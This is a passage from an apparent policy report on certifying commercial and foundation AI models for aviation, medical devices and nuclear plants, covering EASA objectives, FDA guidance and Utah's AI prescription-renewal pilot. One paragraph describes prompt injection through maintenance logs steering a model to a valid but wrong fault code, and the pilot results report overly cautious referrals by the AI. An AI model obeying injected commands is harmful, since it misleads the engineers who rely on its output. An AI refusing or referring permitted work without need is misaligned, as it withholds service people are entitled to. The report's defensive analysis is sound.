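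| IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Verifying the model as it runs | Partly achievable; the integrator can test answers, but the supplier controls the computers |
| CM-01 | Control of versions, changes, problem reports and archives | Needs the supplier |
| QA-01 | Quality assurance with the required independence | Needs the supplier for its share of the work |
| EXP objectives | Explaining the model to engineers and investigators | Partly achievable; EXP-03 may rest on the supplier's documents |

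The seven objectives in the LM-03 row are the most lenient for buyers of commercial models. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain three of them. LM-03 requires the training environment to be qualified if the applicant claims credit for it. LM-04 requires numerical bounds on how well the model generalises. LM-06 requires evidence that changes made between training and use have not degraded the model. Suppliers often compress a language model after training to make it cheaper to run, and a customer may never learn of it.

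If the supplier's documents are inadequate, the integrator must meet these objectives itself. It could perhaps do so for a small vision model by training a replacement and recording the process, but not for a closed language model, because it has neither the training data nor the weights. Some of the missing information may come from the documentation that the EU AI Act requires suppliers to give companies that build on their models.

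An integrator can partly meet LM-04 without the supplier's help. Suppose the model answers 3,000 test questions drawn from real logs and gets 60 wrong. Its measured error rate is 2%, and the 95% upper bound is about 2.5%. This is a legitimate bound for that version of the model and that kind of log, though it doesn't explain why the model works. The questions should come from private records that the supplier has never held. Otherwise, the answers may have been in the model's training data, and the integrator cannot check.

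The ODD is harder. To confirm that testing is complete, EASA expects the tests to cover every pair of values from any two of the ODD's parameters. The earlier form, with 200 components, 50 symptoms and 10 phases of flight, has 100,000 possible inputs, but 10,000 well-chosen ones include every pair. An error that occurs only with one particular combination of all three values would then have a one in ten chance of appearing in the tests. For free text, nobody knows what the parameters are, so the integrator cannot even count the pairs.

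For configuration management (CM-01), EASA wants the applicant to keep versions, reproduce results, track problems and archive the records. The items under control should include the training data for the frozen model, which a supplier of a closed model is unlikely to hand over. An airline may also operate an aircraft for decades, far longer than suppliers usually keep a model available. A contract could oblige the supplier to preserve one version, or to deposit a copy with a third party, but the integrator would have to negotiate this.

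### Why RU-03 has no known means

EASA gives a brief example for objective RU-03, in which an integrator uses only some functions of a complex model, but suggests no means of compliance. The objective makes sense for a vision model with separate outputs for aircraft, birds and vehicles. An integrator that needs only the aircraft output can disconnect the other two and show that nothing receives them.

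No known method removes an ability from a language model in a way that lets a tester prove it is gone. The analysis required by the first half of RU-03 is also a problem, because nobody has a full list of the model's functions.

An integrator could argue that a function is deactivated if its output cannot reach the aircraft, which seems a reasonable reading of the objective's purpose. A filter that accepts only the five fault codes would block any other output.

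An unused ability may still affect the permitted output. For example, the fault-finding task does not need the model to obey commands that appear in a log, but a prompt injection could exploit that ability to produce a valid but wrong code. Blocking other outputs therefore deals with effects through other channels, but not with interference inside the model. Under COTS-7, regulators expect evidence against such interference in commercial chips at levels A and B. An integrator that wants EASA to accept an output filter under RU-03 would probably have to limit who can write the logs and test the model with hostile log entries. Even these measures would only show that the risk is low, not that the ability has been deactivated.

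### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

An integrator can avoid some of these problems by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the integrator fine-tunes the model on its own maintenance logs, EASA's rules on transfer learning apply. Transfer learning means training a model further for a task related to its original one.

RU-02 and RU-03 still apply to the original model, as do nearly all the data objectives and all of LM-01 to LM-15. The integrator can do much of this work by describing the architecture, controlling the fine-tuning data, repeating the training, freezing the result and testing it on its own hardware. However, it cannot meet RU-03. Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that the supplier had suppressed.

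EASA appears to apply the data objectives only to the data used for the new training. It explains that the early layers of a network learn general features, such as edges and colours in images. Developers often freeze these layers and retrain the later ones. This is a fair reason to worry less about the original training data of a vision model. It is less convincing for a language model, which gets nearly all its knowledge from the original training, including any misconceptions about how a valve works. Retraining on a few thousand maintenance logs will correct only some of these misconceptions. The integrator seldom has access to the original data, so it would have to look for the rest through testing.

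Using the same model without fine-tuning would put it in category 1. The integrator would have to verify the trained model and convert it for the target computer, but could do both without the supplier's help. The integrator could also rely on the supplier's documents for LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11, an option that EASA does not mention for transfer learning. If the unmodified model is accurate enough, approval may be easier to gain without fine-tuning.

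The objectives must be reviewed again after any later change. EASA distinguishes changes of installation, application, development environment and computing platform. For example, moving an approved system to another airport is a change of installation, so the integrator must examine how the limits of the ODD differ. None of these four categories covers a supplier replacing the model itself, so the integrator should presumably treat the replacement as a new model and start again with RU-01.

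### Limits on the assurance level

A learned model that met the objectives still could not be used for every function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, EASA will at first accept only learned components that contain nothing at level A or B. EASA also does not allow the level to be lowered merely because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

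This second restriction matters for wrappers and monitors, whose main attraction is that they can make a model's failure less serious. An integrator may still be able to argue that a trusted check lowers the level assigned to the model in the first place, but the integrator should agree this with EASA before designing the system around that argument.

EASA may become more flexible. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its required level reduced by one. An EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. Applicants could also collect service experience in "shadow operations", much like the trial alongside mechanics suggested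 earlier.

### The rules since 2024

Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. It also covers Level 3 systems, which can operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. EASA took comments until 12 August, and its announcement does not mention the reuse objectives (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 also includes large language models and allows off-the-shelf ones, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. Issue 03 excludes artificial general intelligence, but this evidently does not rule out a general-purpose model doing a narrow job.

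The formal rulemaking builds on Issue 02, according to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, so Issue 02 remains important even if Issue 03 changes the reuse section. The first result of the rulemaking was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice covers data-driven AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that it includes guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics.

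A second proposal is to apply these general specifications to the regulations for each area of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) listed it for 2026. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and still described the second proposal as a future step. An integrator planning a product now therefore has to work from concept papers and special conditions.

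Industry has been writing its own standard since 2019, through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. It is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. If both regulators accept it, as they accepted DO-178C, a company could use the same evidence with both. The August 2025 draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), covered only models that do not change in service, learn by supervised training (from examples with known answers) and need no more than level C. It did not cover security or human factors.

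Developers train most current language models partly by reinforcement learning, which appears to put them outside the first edition. The committee planned to cover that technique in a second edition. It had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish the first edition in June 2026. By October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December 2026 and a paper on reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

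### The American approach

EASA began with general objectives, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its AI roadmap, the FAA wants to use existing processes wherever they work, start with less critical functions, and approve models that do not learn in service before those that do. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers must remain accountable.

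An early project was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaced a slower conventional calculation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function in which the pilot makes every decision. It gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process, along with test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a project. The network still had to meet all the usual assurance requirements for level D.

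Collins could describe the training because it controlled the development. A buyer of a closed language model could describe the model's use and test results, but only the supplier could describe the training data. Collins's task was also easier to check, because the conventional calculation gave a reference answer for each input.

The FAA's reservation about ARP6983 is more encouraging for buyers. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on testing the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements:

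| Characteristic | Can the buyer of a closed language model provide evidence? |
|---|---|
| Precision: how closely outputs match the expected ones | Yes, for a narrow task with known answers |
| Behaviour inside and outside the ODD | Only for the inputs it tries |
| Expected error in use | Yes, with enough representative questions |
| Confidence in the output | Partly, by comparing stated confidence with results |
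| Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Partly, by rewording questions |
| Completeness of the data that define the intended behaviour | No, because the supplier keeps the training data |

If a regulator gave most weight to the finished model, a closed supplier's secrecy would be less of an obstacle. The regulator would also rely more on black-box testing, which can support only modest claims. Such testing might be enough for a level D adviser like the Collins function. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

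### Tools whose output someone checks

Language models can enter aviation more easily as tools in an office or workshop. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA proposed the exemption mentioned earlier for AI tools whose output someone fully and independently verifies. It would apply to tools that approved organisations use, and each area of aviation would have its own risk-based filter for deciding which tools need qualification.

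DO-178C already has a similar rule for software tools. A tool needs qualification if it removes, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Tools whose output is verified are exempt because a complete check protects the aircraft regardless of who or what did the work. The requirements are strictest for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, and lighter for tools that could only fail to detect one.

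The word "fully" excludes spot checks. Suppose a model links 1,000 requirements to their tests and makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of the links and catches every mistake there will find about two and leave about 18. A reviewer who checks all the links and catches 90% of the mistakes will leave about two. "Independently" means, at the least, that the reviewer should not ask the same model whether the links are right.

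Omissions are the hardest errors to check for. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) proposes using language models to help engineers trace information across large sets of regulations. If the model lists 30 rules that apply to a new engine, an engineer can look up each one quickly. But the engineer may have to search the whole rulebook to find a thirty-first that the model left out, and the tool was meant to save that work. An organisation that skips this search is relying on the model's list being complete, so by EASA's reasoning it should qualify the tool.

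The exemption therefore suits tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Mechanics partly verify the model's fault code if they inspect the suspected part before replacing it, but not if they replace it just because the explanation sounds plausible.

### What companies are trying

Ryan describes ten finalists that EASA selected from 50 entries for a competition at its AI Days conference in Cologne in September 2026. Several were tools for ground staff, including one that analyses safety reports and Xcert AI, which helps engineers meet certification requirements.

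FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is intended for the cockpit. It helps the crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the system makes its reasoning traceable.

Giving a pilot the final say does not fully verify a cockpit aid's advice. If the aid suggests three airports for a diversion, a pilot under pressure may check their weather and runways but not notice that the aid omitted a better fourth. In its conference paper, EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust such systems too much or too little. If the aid uses a language model, the model's explanation may be as wrong as its recommendation. Such an aid would normally count as Level 1, with a person making the decisions, and would need evidence for its own performance.

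Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications. In November the companies extended their cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

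The documentation work could begin without tool qualification if Airbus's engineers fully check what the model writes. Pilot assistance would be harder to approve, but Airbus may have advantages that an ordinary customer lacks. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, so Airbus could freeze one and run it on its own computers. As a large customer, Airbus could also ask for training records and long-term support in its contract. Neither the weights nor the contract terms would let Airbus deactivate the model's unused abilities, so it would still have to persuade EASA to accept some other protection under RU-03.

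## Foundation models in medical devices and clinics

Doctors and patients already use foundation models for health decisions, while aviation regulators are still drafting their rules. Medicine also has long experience with off-the-shelf software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, first issued guidance on commercial software in 1999, two years before Krodel's survey of avionics companies.

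### Commercial software inside a device

The FDA's current guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), covers any generally available component, such as an operating system, whose life cycle the device maker cannot fully control. The device maker, as the integrator, remains responsible for safety. The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another approach.

The FDA expects "Enhanced" documentation if a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and "Basic" documentation otherwise. The device maker has to assess this risk before counting any protective measures, so adding a wrapper does not move a product from Enhanced to Basic.

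At both levels, the maker identifies the exact version of the component and its patches, explains why the component suits the device, and describes the component's design limits and links to other software. The maker also tests the device with that version, supplies a current list of known defects, and plans how to prevent the use of wrong versions. Ideally, the device checks its software at start-up and, if something is wrong, warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state.

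Enhanced documentation also requires the maker to give assurance that the vendor's development methods were good enough for this use, for example by reviewing the vendor's records. The maker must also show how it will support the device if the vendor changes or abandons the component. If the maker cannot give assurance about the vendor's methods and the residual risk is unacceptable, the FDA warns that the component may not be appropriate. A maker without the vendor's records can therefore argue that its own protections leave an acceptable risk. An avionics company has less room to make that argument under DO-178C at levels A and B.

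The FDA accepts that black-box tests support some claims. But a replacement component brings unknown logic paths, so the agency wants the manufacturer to retest the whole system and say whether the safety functions are isolated from the new component. It also warns that a component on sale today may not exist in two years.

Device makers also follow two international standards. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 14971 requires them to identify hazards, control risks, judge the residual risk and keep using data from devices in service. IEC 62304 covers the software's life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. Under this standard, a bought-in component is "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), and software falls into class A (no injury possible), B (non-serious injury) or C (serious injury or death).

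| What IEC 62304 requires for SOUP | Classes | Prospects for a closed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Record its name, maker and exact version | A, B, C | Possible if the supplier offers a fixed version |
| Specify what it must do, how well, and what hardware and software it needs | B, C | Possible for a narrow task |
| Evaluate the supplier's published list of faults | B, C | Weak, because suppliers publish no complete list |
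| Identify any separation between software items that risk control depends on, and show that it works | C | Possible around the model, but not between abilities inside it |

When classifying software, the maker must assume a failure probability of 1. This is close to the FAA's refusal to give software a failure rate. However, IEC 62304 lets the maker lower the class if something outside the software limits the harm, such as a separate hardware limit on an infusion pump's flow rate. Even then, as Gangopadhyay and colleagues point out, the same technical failure can matter more or less depending on the patient, the user and the clinic, so the worst effect is harder to determine in advance than for an aircraft.

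### Moving urgent scans up the queue

In early 2025 the Israeli company Aidoc obtained FDA clearance for software that flags suspected rib fractures on CT scans. It was the first cleared product built on CARE, the company's own foundation model for medical images. A second clearance, in January 2026, extended the approach to more than a dozen urgent findings in the abdomen. To obtain clearance, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The comparison concerns purpose and performance, so a device built on a foundation model can be cleared by comparison with one that uses a narrower network for the same job.

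The software is permitted for triage. It notifies a specialist and moves a suspicious scan up the reading list, but it may not make the diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan in full. Aidoc has typically tested such software on stored scans from several hospitals, aiming for more than 80% on both sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and specificity (the share of clear scans it does not flag).

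Such a low goal is tolerable only because the use is narrow. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show the condition and both rates are 90%. The software flags 45 of the real cases and 95 clear scans, and misses the other five cases. A radiologist will still read those five, but up to 140 flagged scans may come first, so a missed patient can wait longer than without the software.

Aidoc trained the foundation model itself and can show the FDA how. Its clearances are therefore evidence that a foundation model can win FDA clearance as a medical device, but not that a device maker can do the same with someone else's closed model.

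### A language model with a European certificate

Prof. Valmed, from a German company, uses a language model and a curated library of medical documents to answer doctors' questions. In 2025 it received a CE mark as a class IIb device, which allows the company to sell it across the European Union. Class IIb includes software whose advice could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health, and an outside body must assess the maker's evidence. Only health professionals may use Prof. Valmed, and they can check the sources behind an answer and make the decision themselves. Few devices of this kind have been certified.

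Outsiders can learn little about how well the class IIb software works, because European law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The assessors may have seen strong evidence, but other integrators cannot learn from it.

American companies are moving in the same direction. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first clinical AI platform built for real-time patient care. But the FDA clears a device for a stated use, and it is hard to tell what that use is from a word as broad as "platform".

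### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further by planning to remove the doctor from most decisions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

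The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The system may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. However, the list includes drugs with serious risks, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If an integrator sets the assurance level by the riskiest drug on the list, as with the five fault codes, renewing prescriptions is not a low-risk function.

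A renewal goes through several checks:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the name and queries Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
3. The system asks about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
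4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time. The Surescripts query is an exact check against outside facts, but no database can confirm that a patient has mentioned every new symptom.

Doctors withdraw in stages. The table's last column applies the 3/n rule, assuming that each patient has one renewal and the reviewers find no errors.

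| Stage | Doctor's role | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 patients | Reviews each renewal after the system has issued it | 0.3% |
| All later patients | Reviews 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

Sampling is a weak way to find rare errors. If the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, it will issue about 24 dangerous renewals in a year. A 5% sample has a 29% chance of missing all of them. Even when the sample contains one, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks before anyone reviews it.

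The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors and the AI agree, but sets no pass mark. A later Utah pilot, in which a chatbot from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, requires them to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### What the first months showed

Before launch, the main evidence was the company's comparison of its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that this helped Utah decide to proceed. But renewing a prescription depends on noticing that a familiar treatment no longer suits the patient, whereas urgent care involves new complaints. As with Ariane 5, success in one use is weak evidence for another until someone has compared the two uses.

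Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, converted below to approximate figures per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
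| Refer to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. Neither rate is high enough to pass the test for the psychiatric pilot. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, and it could not catch a mistake that the AI and the first doctor shared. Both doctors relied on the information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about. An independent channel would have to include new interviews with some of the patients.

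The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk in disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers had found that the system was vulnerable to deliberate attacks by users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because Doctronic will measure most outcomes in later stages.

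After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, with a doctor approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare describes the next stage as a review of a 10% sample, but the agreement calls for a review of every case. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months, so the pilot would have needed the extension to continue beyond October 2026.

### The dispute over who answers for a renewal

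In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it went live. Officials refused the next day. They argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot met the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. This is a fair defence of the first stage but does not cover the later ones. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

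The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement with doctors does not by itself show safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses significant problems, and opposes any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists. It also considers liability unsettled. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a March analysis in JAMA Health Forum similarly found limited evidence before launch, though it also found meaningful guardrails.

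Liability is a weakness of the pilot. Utah agreed not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. In the last stage, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of someone who has never seen the case. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But insurance pays after an injury, and the person who accepts a risk should be able to refuse it beforehand. The state or Doctronic can end the whole pilot at any time, but at that stage most renewals would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them.

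Utah could waive only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### Approving an update before it exists

A device maker normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or performance. Since December 2022, American law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what counts as passing, and the resulting benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the original device, the maker can later make those changes without another application.

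For example, the plan for a scan reader might allow retraining on images from new scanners if sensitivity does not fall. Showing that it has not fallen takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 93%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the maker needs about 1,700 scans from patients with the condition for each version. It needs fewer if both versions read the same scans and make mostly the same mistakes.

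This approach is useful to the maker of a device that contains a language model, provided the supplier offers fixed versions. The plan could specify a set of private test cases and let the maker switch to a newer model only if it passes them. It could not cover a change that the supplier makes without notice, because the maker could not test the changed model before patients received its answers. ASTM F3269 is also meant to let engineers replace a complex function after approval, but it relies on a monitor and backup to keep the new version safe. The tests have to be much better under the FDA's plans because safety depends on them.

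### Advice outside the device rules

Many medical uses of language models never reach the FDA. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional rather than a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for its advice independently and need not rely mainly on it.

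In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. The agency had treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The table shows how the status of a single language model can vary.

| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
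| Suggests a treatment to a doctor and shows the guidelines behind it | Not a device |
| Finds tumours on a scan | Device |
| Sold to tell patients whether they need a hospital | Device |
| General chatbot that a patient happens to ask about chest pain | Usually not a device, because the supplier did not intend it for diagnosis |

In aviation, the amount of scrutiny depends on the worst effect a failure could have. In medicine, it also depends on who reads the tool's output and what the company intended the tool to do. A tool that suggests cancer treatments to doctors may therefore avoid review, while one that flags broken ribs must go through it.

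The FDA has asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives advice but cannot make rules, about devices that generate text or images. In November 2024 the committee discussed how to test and monitor these devices, including those built on another company's foundation model, where the device maker may know little about the training data. In November 2025 it discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had yet authorised.

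### How well people catch the errors

The decision-support exemption, the European certificate and Utah's first stage all depend on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. Three experiments tested this by showing clinicians wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), clinicians worked through written cases with advice from a deliberately biased model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors on three of six cases.

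| Experiment | Participants | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | The most experienced group rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong; for the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from 73%; with explanations of the AI's reasoning, it fell by 9.1 |
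| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI | Diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than with error-free advice |

Experience helped, but even the best readers were much less accurate after a wrong suggestion. Explanations made no clear difference, which is a problem for an exemption that assumes professionals can judge an AI's advice by reviewing its basis. The cases were artificial and included far more AI errors than a good product would make, but a doctor in a clinic might look less carefully after months of correct answers.

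Relying on AI may also weaken clinicians' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the fall, but an integrator should not assume that a human backup will stay as skilled as at the start.

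Patients are less able to check an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person was asked to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

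When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they chose the right action no more often than the control group. Many left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

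The models in this trial already had the medical knowledge, so a higher exam score would not necessarily have helped, though newer models are much stronger and may produce better questions. The trial is a reason to test the person and the model together, just as the FAA wants integrators to test software on the real chip. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do.

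A study in Nairobi had better results. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, and OpenAI built a tool called AI Consult that runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice and red for a possible safety problem. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. In a sample of records rated by independent doctors, the clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

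One likely reason is that clinicians at Penda form a plan before the model comments, whereas the doctors in the experiments received the wrong suggestion while they were still deciding. AI Consult resembles the F-16's ground collision system in this respect. Penda also coached its staff to respond to the warnings. The study found no significant difference in how patients fared, and OpenAI staff co-wrote it, so a trial that measures health outcomes is still needed.

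### Aviation's methods under medical names

Several aerospace methods are already in use in medicine, though usually in a weaker form.

| Aerospace method | Medical version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting functions | A device's intended use; Utah's list of drugs | The model keeps its other abilities |
| Wrapper | The Surescripts check and a block on controlled substances | Cannot tell whether the patient's answers are complete |
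| Assurance levels | IEC 62304's classes; the FDA's two levels of documentation | Exempt software has no level, however serious an error could be |
| Staged introduction | Utah's withdrawal of doctors | No pass marks in the first agreement |
| Monitor with a backup | Referral to a doctor | The monitor is often another AI model |

The last weakness applies to Doctronic, which planned to have a language model judge every conversation. Such a judge may help find bad answers, but it is not the small, fully verified monitor that F3269 calls for.

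Two aviation practices are largely absent. The first is setting a limit on how often a serious failure may occur. Utah collects rates of agreement but has not published a tolerable rate of harmful renewals, so nobody can say how much evidence would be enough to end a stage. The second is searching systematically for common causes of failure. Separate approvals for each product would not reveal that hundreds of clinics use tools built on one model.

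### The case for admitting AI sooner

Delaying deployment also carries risk. Penda estimated that, across all its clinics, AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Some of those errors would be harmless, but a provider that waited two years for perfect evidence would allow tens of thousands of errors that it could probably have prevented.

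According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions filled accounts for about 30% of the problem. These figures are part of Doctronic's case for its own product, and the 30% includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help. Still, a patient who runs out of blood thinners because no doctor is available is in danger.

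Doctronic also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, whereas its system asks a full set of questions each time. In May, the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record, taking into account how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The American College of Physicians replies that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning patients to the AI or to their usual clinic and counting missed doses, hospital admissions and overlooked complications.

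Utah has widened its programme without waiting for such a trial. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state added three more pilots in October 2026, including one that covers first prescriptions for acne. To renew a prescription, the system only has to check whether a clinician's earlier decision about the patient still holds. A first prescription has no earlier decision to check, so even a perfect record on renewals would be weak evidence that an AI can make one safely.

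## Commercial equipment and AI in nuclear plants and other infrastructure

American nuclear plants must by law follow a formal procedure, called commercial-grade dedication, before they rely on an ordinary commercial product for safety. The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, by contrast, is not binding.

Plants need the procedure because fewer suppliers now run the quality-assurance programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for safety equipment. Many had dropped it by the 1990s, when utilities were struggling to replace ageing analogue instruments. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for utilities, published its *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (TR-106439) in 1996 to explain how to apply dedication to digital products. A draft of the NRC's *RG 1.250* (2022) confirms that its staff accept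 the method.

### How dedication works

The legal basis is Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21). The current text, in eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, requires "reasonable assurance" that the product will perform its safety function, so that it can count as equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme. The manufacturer, the plant or a third party may do the work, and whoever does it must also keep records and report defects.

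The engineers first establish what the product has to do for safety and how it could fail. They then choose its critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance once someone has verified them. There are four ways to verify them:

- **Tests and inspections:** the buyer examines the delivered product.
- **Supplier survey:** the buyer visits the supplier and reviews its design work, quality controls and records.
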